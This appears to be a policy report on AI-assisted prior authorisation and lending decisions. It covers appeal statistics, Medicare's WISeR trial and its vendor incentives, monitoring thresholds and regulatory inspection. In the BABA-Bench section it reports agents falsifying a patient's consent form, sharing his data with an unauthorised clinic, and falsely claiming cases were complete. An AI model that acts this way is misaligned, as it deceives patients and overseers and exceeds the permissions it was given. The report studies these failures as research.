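Insurance records show a similar pattern. Michal Horný and colleagues studied 51,299 denied claims from 2017 to 2019 and found that households earning under $50,000 were less likely to contest a denial, according to UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*. Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed* reports that these households also won slightly less often, at 48% against 52% for households earning above $100,000. The claims were for care already given, and the researchers couldn't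 tell whether the patient or the doctor's office had contested the denials.

Insurers also deny poorer patients' claims more often. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* reports that insurers denied 2.11% of preventive-care claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02% from those earning $100,000 or more. An insurer that learns only from appeals will therefore get the least information about some of the patients whose claims it denies most often.

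### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 12% of them, or 120, and the insurer reverses 80% of those, or 96. If every appeal was decided correctly, those 96 denials were wrong. Nobody has checked the 880 denials that patients didn't appeal, so the total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 96 to 976.

If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, the share of denials that were wrong lies between *ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*). The width of this range, 1 − *a*, depends only on the share of denials that patients appeal, so even a 95% reversal rate does not narrow it.

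| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

Doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win, which would make the error rate across all denials lower than the rate among appealed ones. But a patient who doesn't know she can appeal may have as strong a case as one who does.

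The lower limit is also somewhat uncertain. A reversal may be based on a document that the insurer didn't have when it denied the request, in which case the patient was due the scan but the first reviewer made no mistake. Some upheld denials are also wrong, like the one for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test.

The insurer can narrow the range by rechecking a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Suppose clinicians reread 200 of the 880 and find 30 wrong, or 15%. The true rate among the 880 is then probably between 10% and 21%, which puts the total number of wrong denials between about 190 and 280. At 20 minutes a file and $150 an hour, rereading the 200 files would cost about $10,000. The clinicians shouldn't know the original decision, so the insurer should mix in some approved requests.

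For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), coding experts and physicians re-examined a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of the requests the insurers denied met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2018, appeals had reversed 86,193 of 1.5 million denials (just under 6%). Most denials were right, but appeals seem to have exposed fewer than half of the wrong ones.

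AHIP called the report misleading and pointed out that plans had approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). That figure doesn't show whether the denials were right. A better objection is that some of the 13% resulted from unclear rules. Insurers had applied extra criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and official guidance didn't make clear whether they were allowed to.

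In other cases, the insurer had said documents were missing when the file already contained enough evidence. An agent that leaves records unopened would make the same mistake.

### Agents on the patient's side

If effort and confusion stop people from appealing, a cheap agent could help. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulations, each built from a real case in which an advocate had helped a patient get care. A typical simulation has seven parties, such as insurers, clinics and equipment suppliers. The agent starts with a short brief and a few contacts, and must find out who pays, who has to sign and what each party needs. Offices fail to answer, deadlines pass, and the agent can't take back an appeal it has submitted or records it has sent to the wrong party.

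The simulator checked every action for permission and evidence as the agent took it. Across 1,974 runs, agents got the patient everything they needed in 46.7%, but did so without breaking a rule in only 33.8%. Claude Opus 5 got the full result most often, in 81.6% of its runs, and followed all the rules in 52.5%. No model passed more than 29% of runs on the hardest cases.

Most of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent. In one case, a man wanted a mobility scooter and let the agent contact his family doctor's office. The agent ticked a box on a form stating that he had reviewed how to withdraw his consent, though it had never discussed this with him. It then gave his date of birth and insurance number to a wheelchair clinic that he hadn't authorised. The agent falsified the form in all sixteen runs that got him everything he needed.

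False reports of success could be worse for someone with an appeal deadline. Of 717 final reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, 32% were wrong. If an agent falsely reports that it filed a patient's appeal, she may not find out until the deadline has passed.

When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified list of steps for each case, the models' pass rates rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and from 44.0% to 97.2%. Insurers could therefore make patients' agents much more reliable by publishing exactly how to appeal each kind of denial. General advice probably wouldn't be enough, because the agents already had 15 guides to procedures such as prior authorisation.

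The simulations have no human baseline and all come from one advocacy platform. They also cover matters such as transport and food assistance, so the scores measure more than success in appeals.

Writing the letter is easier. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a request for each of 45 synthetic patients, and gave them the medical history but not the insurer's likely grounds for denial. The three models' average scores for qualities such as accuracy and the case for treatment ranged from 11.69 to 11.98 out of 12.

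The letters often lacked the details that insurers use to process a request. GPT-4o never included a billing code, and the other two models included one in about half of their letters. Only 12 of the 135 letters specified how long the approval should last. Software could fill in both details from the clinic's records. Awan and Raza found no invented medical facts, but they checked only five letters in full detail and had given the models everything they needed. They didn't test whether the letters would win approval, and the letters were first requests rather than appeals.

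### Will cheap appeals restore the balance?

Software such as PxDx reduced the time Cigna spent on denying small claims, and making appeals easier to file could increase it again. If 600 of 1,000 patients appealed instead of 120, an insurer that spent half an hour on each appeal would need 300 hours instead of 60. It would then have a good reason to stop issuing denials that it expects to reverse.

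AI agents might also automate the appeals. Patients' agents can send weak requests as easily as strong ones, and insurers may respond by demanding more documents or spending less time on each file. When Chen and colleagues put an agent on each side, the agents completed none of the 23 cases. Large hospitals may also get good agents before small clinics do, which would leave poorer patients further behind.

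Neither BABA-Bench nor the letter study tested how an insurer would respond to many more appeals. The hope seems better founded where the law requires a new human reviewer, because the insurer can't automatically refuse every automated appeal. Free help for patients would strengthen it further. The Commonwealth Fund counts consumer assistance programmes in 31 states and the District of Columbia, though federal funding for them has ended. Such a programme could have an agent draft the appeal while an employee confirms the patient's consent and checks that the insurer received the appeal.

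### What should follow a reversal

When an insurer reverses a denial, its staff should record why. The patient may have sent new evidence, the agent may have missed evidence or misread a rule, or two clinicians may have disagreed. If the agent was at fault, other patients are probably affected, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes.

Suppose the appeal over the knee scan shows that the agent never searches the system where physiotherapists file their letters. The insurer should immediately stop the agent from proposing denials for lack of physiotherapy and send those requests to nurses. The agent can keep approving scans, because this fault doesn't cause wrong approvals.

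Staff would then search the case records for earlier denials that had the same stated reason and were made without searching the same system. If they find 400, and patients appealed at the Medicare Advantage rate, about 46 would have appealed and 354 would not. Clinicians should reread all 354, which would take 118 hours at 20 minutes each. The insurer should approve the scans that met its criteria, repay patients who paid for their own, and tell the patients what went wrong. Patients whose denials still stand should get a corrected letter and a new appeal period.

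Reopening old cases costs money and may invite lawsuits, so insurers and lenders may not do it unless they have to. Medicare rules let a plan reopen its own decisions, but a patient who never appealed can't rely on the plan to do so. British financial rules go further by requiring firms to look for the root causes of complaints, and they tell firms to consider redress for customers who suffered from the same problem but never complained.

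US regulators could do more with the appeals data they already have. In 2026, HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's administrators find and fix the causes of the many nursing-facility denials that insurers later reverse. The administrators neither agreed nor disagreed. Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers whose denials are overturned on appeal too often, but an insurer could avoid that penalty by rejecting more appeals. Penalties based on outside review of randomly chosen denials would be harder to avoid.

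A lender has fewer appeals to learn from than an insurer, so it needs to combine complaints and corrected credit reports with its own random checks of refusals. It can't simply grant an old application, because the borrower's finances may have changed, but it can offer her a new assessment without a fee or another credit search on her file. If she has since borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, fair redress could include the extra interest.

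## Monitoring a live programme: Medicare's AI prior-authorisation trial

Appeals reveal mistakes one case at a time, often weeks after the decision. Someone also has to monitor the whole programme while it runs, so that the deployer can stop an agent that has begun to refuse too many requests or take too long. The best public example is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), which began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, chose technology companies to help review requests for certain treatments using AI.

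This evidence comes from live use of AI-assisted review, but the public knows too little about the vendors' software to tell whether any of it is an agent that works a case over many steps.

### How the trial works

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays patients' bills directly, has rarely required approval in advance. WISeR introduced it for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), the agency looked for services that had published coverage criteria and were prone to fraud or overuse, and tried to exclude any for which a delay would put patients at risk. Each state in the trial has one vendor.

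A doctor can request approval before treating the patient, or treat the patient first and then send the bill. In the second case, the vendor reviews the medical records before Medicare pays. Software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives vendors three days to answer a request, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a specialist at the vendor. But she can appeal only after she has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and been refused payment. A patient who can't risk owing the money may therefore never get to appeal.

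Vendors can also dismiss a request without considering whether the patient needs the treatment, for instance because the patient's Medicare number is missing. The doctor then has to submit a new request.

CMS said it would audit the vendors' decisions, collect data on response times and reversals, and survey doctors and patients. It also planned to track later events such as emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths. If a vendor performs badly, CMS can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or end the vendor's participation.

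### What the payment rewards

CMS normally pays the contractors that review Medicare claims according to what the reviews cost, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). WISeR vendors instead receive a share of the spending they avert. For each refusal that qualifies, the payment is

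*B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*.

*B* is what Medicare typically pays in that area for the treatment and anything billed with it. *d* is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. *q* is 1 if the vendor's quality score is at least 85%, 0.95 if it is from 60% to 84%, and 0.90 if it is lower.

Stimulator services cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). If *d* is 3%, a vendor with a high quality score earns $17,200 × 0.97 × 0.25, or $4,171, for refusing one. A vendor with the lowest score earns $3,754, and neither vendor is paid for an approval.

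The quality adjustment therefore does little to discourage refusals. Suppose a vendor with a high score issues 1,000 qualifying refusals of equal value. If it issued 1,112 and its score fell to the lowest level, it would still earn slightly more, because 1,112 × 0.9 is 1,000.8.

CMS points to stronger safeguards in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A vendor loses the payment for a refusal if the doctor successfully resubmits within 120 days or wins an appeal. It can earn only one payment per patient for each treatment, however many times it refuses, and it pays for every review.

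How well this works depends on the price of the treatment. Suppose doctors get 70% of a vendor's wrong refusals reversed by resubmitting, and each clinical review costs the vendor $50. A wrong refusal then costs the vendor an average of $85 in reviews. For a stimulator, the vendor can expect to earn 30% of $4,171, or about $1,250. For an injection that costs Medicare $600, it can expect only about $44, so it loses money on the refusal. The vendor therefore has the strongest incentive to refuse wrongly when the treatment is expensive or the doctor rarely resubmits.

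The formula also gives the vendor its share whether the doctor gives up or agrees that the patient didn't need the treatment, because the refusal stands in both cases. If a doctor resubmits on day 121 and the vendor approves, the rules as written seem to let the vendor keep its payment for the earlier refusal.

The threat of losing all payment, or of being removed from the trial, could outweigh these incentives for a vendor. But CMS has to find the wrong refusals first, so its auditors should concentrate on expensive treatments that a vendor refused and nobody requested again.

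### The first months

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the trial and published about 1,000 pages of them. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. If it did, Ohio's early approval rate can't be used to judge how well the AI performs.

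CMS wrote to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson describes the letters and the replies in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

| Vendor | CMS's complaint | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days | Took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and said clinical reviews were unaffected |
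| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its portal was still not working by 5 February, a month after the original deadline | None in the released records |

Only the letter to Virtix questioned the decisions themselves. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the three-day deadline. The law firm Parker Poe notes in *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) that this finding concerned the company's operations, not the accuracy of its AI.

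The most detailed figures on delays come from Washington state. In April 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the trial, published *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report based on data from the state's hospitals. According to the report, the University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers due within three. In a separate survey of 16 hospitals by the state hospital association, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks.

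The first of these figures covers a single hospital system. The second comes from hospitals that have to do the extra paperwork. It isn't clear what they measured, because the report describes the four to eight weeks both as the wait for approval and as the time to complete the procedure. There was also no comparison with hospitals outside the trial. Even so, CMS's own action against Virtix supports the claim that answers were late.

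Several causes of delay are unrelated to AI. Each request needs a tracking number from Medicare's claims system, which can take 24 to 36 hours to arrive. Virtix's portal showed updates only to the hospital employee who had submitted the request, so colleagues couldn't follow it up when that person was away. A patient could also wait weeks even if the vendor answered every request on time, if it refused twice and the doctor needed several days to prepare each resubmission.

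AI may still have contributed. If the software fails to approve requests that meet the criteria, it lengthens the clinicians' queue. To tell these causes apart, a monitor needs to know when each request entered and left each stage, including the wait for a letter after the decision. The published figures don't include these times.

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old patient in Cantwell's report, had back pain so severe that he couldn't leave the house. The vendor refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. A table of final outcomes would list his case as an approval, without the refusal or the delay.

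The refusal figures are also hard to interpret. According to EFF, two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. That is a high rate for treatments that Medicare had usually covered without prior authorisation. But some of the refusals may have been repeat refusals for the same patient, or of requests with incomplete paperwork, and nobody has published a check of how many were wrong.

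In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a human review, Healthcare Dive reported in March. It took the figures from EFF, which had taken them from The Washington Post. If the review took place before the vendor replied to the doctors, clinicians approved 58% of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). That would mean the software was poor at identifying requests to refuse and the clinicians were a real safeguard. If the review took place only after doctors had resubmitted their requests, many patients were first refused care that was later approved.

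### The government's case and the fight in Congress

CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of US health spending, and argues that unnecessary procedures can also injure patients. It has some evidence that prior authorisation helps. Medicare's spending on a group of outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections, fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, partly because Medicare had begun to require approval. When Medicare required approval for regular ambulance journeys, evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths.

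Those programmes are good evidence that advance approval can reduce spending without obvious harm, but they are weaker evidence for WISeR because its vendors earn more when they refuse more requests. CMS described the evidence for AI in this work as "nascent". Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape.

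The trial is still fairly small. KFF found that about 207,500 people with traditional Medicare in the six states received at least one of the selected services in 2024, and expected a modest effect in the first year. The trial could grow, because a CMS planning document released to EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions.

WISeR's savings will be hard to measure. Skin substitutes accounted for 83% of national spending on the selected services in 2024, and CMS expects a separate national price cut to reduce spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026. Anyone who compares total spending before and after the launch would credit WISeR with savings that came from lower prices.

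A better method is to count treatments in each state and compare the change with that in a similar state outside the trial. CMS chose these six states partly because such comparisons were possible. If injections fell by 20% in Washington and by 5% in the comparison state, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 15 percentage points. That figure would cover the whole programme, including the approval requirement and the payments for refusals. To measure the effect of the AI alone, a vendor would have to pick requests at random and have clinicians review them without the software.

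CMS has promised an independent evaluation. By early December 2026, most of the public results had come from EFF's lawsuit, hospitals and journalists. Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

Congress has also come close to stopping the trial. In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The health department disagreed, arguing that the notice was only guidance. GAO's decision helped opponents seek a repeal, but on 16 July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking it up. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill that included a ban on funding for WISeR, but the bill stalled. A temporary spending law keeps the trial running until 11 December, so opponents can try again in the next spending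 bill. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

### A denial rate that doubled

Two years before the trial, a Senate subcommittee investigated how large Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Its 2024 report found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for these requests rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its reviews.

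KFF says algorithms used by large insurers have substantially increased denials of post-acute care. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Insurers relaxed many approval rules in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the starting figure may have been unusually low. The company could also have received weaker requests in 2022, changed its criteria or given its reviewers different instructions.

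Good case records would help separate these explanations. The insurer could compare similar requests that staff reviewed with and without the software, or check whether denials rose in each region when it introduced the software there. Clinicians could also review a sample of denials from both years using the same criteria. If a larger share were wrong in the later year, the insurer would have a problem whether or not the software had caused it.

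A monitor can act before knowing the cause of a problem. If denials double without explanation, that is enough reason to stop an agent from proposing more while someone investigates.

### What to measure and when to pause

The table below lists measures for an insurer and a lender. WISeR provides no evidence about lending, so the credit column is adapted from the insurance one. The limits are examples, and each deployer would have to choose its own before launch.

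| Measure | Insurance | Credit | Pause and investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Days from the first request to the final answer, including resubmissions | Days from application to final answer, including requests for documents | More than 5% of answers in a week are late |
| Refusals | By treatment, doctor's office and patient group | By type of loan, neighbourhood and applicant group | The rate rises by more than chance would explain |
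| Reversals | On resubmission, on appeal and in random rechecks | After complaints and in random rechecks | Rechecks find that more than 5% of refusals were wrong |
| Abandoned requests | Refused, dismissed or incomplete, with no further request in 120 days | Withdrawn by the borrower or closed as incomplete | The rate doubles, or one group's rises much faster |
| Reviewer disagreement | Share of proposed refusals that clinicians change | Share of proposed refusals that underwriters change | The share suddenly rises, or falls while reviewers miss planted errors |
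| Later harm | Emergency visits, admissions and new opioid prescriptions after a refusal | Missed payments after an approval, or a costlier loan elsewhere after a refusal | Staff trace one serious harm to a mistake that the agent could repeat |

Averages can hide the worst delays. If 95 patients get an answer in one day and five wait for 40, the average is just under three days. The monitor should also report the share of late answers and the longest wait. If a vendor dismisses a request and the doctor sends a new one, the monitor should measure the wait from the first request.

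The limit for refusals has to allow for chance. Suppose an insurer gets 200 requests a week for one treatment and normally refuses 15% of them. The standard error, which measures how much the weekly rate varies by chance, is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. An alarm set three standard errors above normal would go off at 46 refusals, or 23%. With 13 such treatments, there would be about one false alarm a year. At two standard errors there would be about 15, and staff might ignore the alarms.

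That alarm would usually miss a slow rise from 15% to 18%. Over 12 weeks, however, the insurer would have 2,400 requests and a standard error of 0.7 points, so it could easily detect the same rise. The insurer therefore needs a quarterly check as well as a weekly one.

The refusal rate can also change even if the vendor judges requests the same way. WISeR's rules exempt doctors from review if they submit at least ten requests and the vendor approves at least 90% of them. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 requests come from doctors with a 95% approval rate and the rest from doctors with a 75% rate. The vendor refuses 170 requests, or 17%. Once the first group is exempt, it refuses 150 of the remaining 600, or 25%, although it treats those requests as before. The monitor should compare refusal rates for the same doctors over time.

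Later harm takes the longest to appear and is the hardest to attribute. The patients an insurer refuses may already be sicker or healthier than those it approves, so a simple comparison of the two groups' hospital admissions can mislead. Insurers and lenders cannot rely on these outcomes to catch a sudden fault, so the faster measures need firm limits.

A pause should remove only the power causing the problem, as with the agent that missed the physiotherapists' letters. If a lender's agent approves unaffordable loans, the pause should remove only its power to approve loans.

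Either way, people have to take over the work, and a pause without enough staff would create a new delay. An insurer could automatically approve overdue requests for low-risk treatments, much as Innovaccer planned to do in Ohio. This would cost the insurer some money but spare patients the wait. A lender can't safely approve overdue loan applications in the same way.

Whoever can order the pause shouldn't earn more when the agent refuses more requests. In a programme like WISeR, that excludes the vendor and leaves the decision to CMS, which then needs the data daily. When CMS wrote to Genzeon on 6 February, some cases had already waited 23 days for a letter. A daily count of requests more than three days old could have exposed that backlog almost three weeks earlier.

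## Inspection and audit by regulators and outsiders

A deployer that monitors its own agent also chooses what to measure and what to publish. Regulators, and sometimes researchers or campaign groups, can check whether its account is accurate. The evidence below comes from rules, minutes of regulators' meetings and released government records. It includes no report of a completed inspection of a long-running agent that decides on care or credit.

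### What an examiner can ask for and test

Examiners usually start with documents, such as the insurer's AI policy, test results and vendor contracts, which are weak evidence on their own. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) that when he asks insurers how they govern AI, the most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He had heard this mostly in conversation and seen little of it in writing, according to minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). He said an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process.

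An examiner can also read a sample of finished cases, including the original documents, and decide each one again. The examiner should choose the sample, because an insurer would be tempted to pick its best files. The sample should include requests that the agent closed as incomplete.

An examiner can replay a case by giving the agent the same file again. Running the old version of the agent can show how a mistake arose, and running the current version can show whether it would happen again. But the record contains only the replies to the old version's requests. If the current version requests a different document from the doctor's office, the examiner has to make up the reply.

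Matched test applicants are invented people whose files differ in one detail, such as a name or an address. They suit lending better than health insurance, where a request needs a plan member, a doctor and a medical chart. In the US, knowingly making a false statement to a bank to get a loan is a federal crime, so testers from private groups usually pose as people making enquiries and stop before applying. A regulator can avoid this legal risk by ordering the lender to run the invented files through a test copy of its system.

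| Method | What it shows best | What it can miss | If the agent has changed since the last visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the deployer promised, tested and approved | Whether staff and the agent do what the documents describe | Reveals the change only if the deployer logged it |
| Finished cases | What happened to real applicants | Rare errors, and evidence that nobody gathered | Mixes the versions unless the examiner samples each one |
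| Replayed cases | Whether a change altered the decision | How outsiders would have answered new questions | Compares the versions directly, if the vendor kept the old one |
| Matched applicants | Whether one detail affects treatment | Most errors unrelated to that detail | Tests only the version now in use |

An examiner who samples files at random from a whole year can easily miss a fault introduced by a recent change to the agent. Suppose an insurer's agent handles the same number of requests every month, and the vendor rewrites its instructions at the start of November. In January an examiner draws 120 files at random from the past year. About 20 will come from the new version. If that version makes a serious mistake in 5% of cases, the chance that none of the 20 contains one is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the examiner instead draws 60 files from each version, the chance of missing the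 fault falls to about 5%.

An examiner needs a dated list of every change to the model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions. The model's version number isn't enough. Imsirovic described tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models performed 59% better at simulated cyberattacks when allowed ten times as much computing, without any retraining. An insurer could likewise change what its agent does, without changing the model, by giving the agent more time or wider access.

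The examiner should also run whole cases, because Quick and colleagues warn that testing the parts separately may not show how agents will interact.

### How US states examine insurers

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which explains how regulators will apply existing law. Each state decides whether to issue it. Insurers are expected to keep a written programme for governing AI, including systems they buy from vendors, and the bulletin lists the records that an examiner may request. Trade groups objected to the word "bias" because it was not the legal standard the industry used, but the commissioners kept it, according to ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving ‘Bias’ in Text*. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin by early 2026.

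The commissioners have also drafted a questionnaire for examiners, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*. Its fifth version, released for comment in September 2026, explicitly includes agentic AI. The four parts cover how many AI systems the insurer uses, how it governs them, the details of its high-risk models and the data they use. The first part lists prior authorisation in the same row as other utilisation management.

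Examiners can ask insurers several questions that are well suited to agents. They can ask how the insurer assesses a system's autonomy and the reversibility of its actions, how staff find and resolve errors, and whether the insurer cut jobs when it introduced the system. For a high-risk model, they can also ask for the version number and the date of the last test.

However, an insurer could answer the questionnaire honestly and still reveal little about an agent:

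- One column counts generative and agentic models together. An insurer with an agent that closes requests could report the same number as one whose model only drafts letters.
- The insurer sets the criteria for calling a model high-risk, although examiners can ask to see its risk assessment.
- The definition of direct consumer impact mostly leaves out administrative tools. An insurer might put an agent that collects documents in that category, even though a request for a missing note can delay or end a case.
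- The section on high-risk models asks for a model's version but not for the version of its instructions or a list of its permissions.

Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting the questionnaire in March 2026. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately. The pilot was due to run through September, and the commissioners aimed to adopt a final version of the questionnaire at their autumn meeting. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that insurers had criticised the plan before the pilot began.

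The questionnaire is optional for states, and regulators keep the answers confidential, so it may help examiners but won't inform patients. California is gathering information more openly. In November its insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

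### Vendors outside the regulator's reach

A state can require an insurer to answer questions, but the vendor may be the only company that knows how the agent works. Minutes from NAIC (2025) show that in December 2025 the commissioners released a draft framework for vendors that covered all lines of insurance. Vendors would have to register, attest to compliance every year, give regulators access and report material changes, according to Carlton Fields' *NAIC’s Third-Party Data and Model Vendors Regulatory Framework Strikes Some Sour Notes*.

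By August 2026 the draft covered only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies. Even if states adopt it, it would not cover a company that supplies a prior-authorisation agent to a health insurer.

The commissioners received 11 comment letters on that draft. NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026) summarises the main complaints. Critics said that vendors would have to certify compliance they can't control, that confidentiality would vary between states, and that the filings would duplicate existing ones. They also doubted that registration would really be voluntary, and wanted an objective definition of a material change.

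The last request is reasonable, especially for agents, whose vendors can edit instructions at any time. One option is for the vendor to run 500 stored cases before and after each edit, and notify the regulator if more than 2% of the decisions changed beyond the normal variation between runs. This would give the vendor an objective rule, and small edits that changed nothing important would need no filing.

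### How US bank examiners question lenders

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every bank examination, according to sources who spoke to Reuters, as relayed in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026). Examiners ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending. They also ask what human oversight exists, whether the bank can shut a system down, whether the system can reach data it was never meant to see, and whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's standards.

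These are good questions for an agent, but examiners have little written guidance on what counts as a good answer. They relied on 2011 guidance about model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from wrong or misused models, until the federal bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new version covers testing, monitoring and vendors' models, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly.

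The guidance may therefore only partly cover a lender's agent. If the agent calls a statistical model that predicts defaults, the guidance applies to that model but not to the agent that chose which income figure to enter. The guidance also excludes simple rule engines.

The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Examiners won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law, as KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains.

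The regulators said that they would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. Detailed rules written in early 2026 might already be out of date, which is one reason to wait. But the regulators didn't need to predict how the technology would develop to ask banks to keep a list of changes and save complete case records.

Under the Bank Service Company Act, US bank regulators can examine many of the services that outside companies perform for banks, a power that state insurance regulators generally lack. They could use it to inspect a vendor whose agent works for dozens of lenders, but it doesn't cover services for mortgage companies that aren't affiliated with a bank.

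### Supervisors in Europe, Britain and Singapore

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It is addressed to national supervisors and covers insurers' AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, which could include some prior-authorisation agents.

The opinion interprets existing insurance law and creates no new duties. Under it, insurers should match their controls to the risk, keep records, make outcomes explainable, arrange human oversight and take responsibility for systems they buy. These measures help with supervising agents, but the opinion has no requirements specific to agents.

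For credit, European supervisors also rely mainly on general rules. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a technology vendor's contract must give the bank or insurer and its supervisors rights to inspect and audit the vendor if it supports a critical or important function. A lender's underwriting agent could well count as supporting such a function. This gives European supervisors a clearer way to inspect the vendor than US insurance regulators have.

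In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it prefers to apply its existing rules on consumer protection and senior managers' responsibilities rather than write separate rules for AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has applied model risk principles since 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Neither approach exempts agents, but lenders have to work out for themselves how rules written for people and models apply to agents.

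Singapore's central bank has gone further, proposing guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover generative AI and agents at all financial institutions. The guidelines would have each institution keep an inventory of its AI and rate every use by potential impact, complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it.

A separate government framework, published in January 2026, deals entirely with agents. It recommends limiting each agent's tools and data, giving it an identity that staff can trace, and requiring human approval at set points, such as before irreversible actions. It also advises deployers to test whole tasks, introduce agents gradually and keep monitoring them. The framework is more specific about agents than the US, European or British texts, but it isn't written specifically for lenders or insurers. It is also voluntary, so an examiner could use it as a checklist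 but couldn't penalise a lender for ignoring it.

### Who performs the AI Act's assessments

The EU's AI Act requires two assessments for the credit and insurance systems that it classes as high-risk. They become mandatory in December 2027.

The provider, usually the vendor, performs the conformity assessment before the system goes on the market by checking its own documentation and quality controls against the Act's requirements. The Act does not require an outside body to take part for these uses, so readers may expect more independence from the term "assessment" than the law provides. A bank that builds its own credit agent has to assess it itself.

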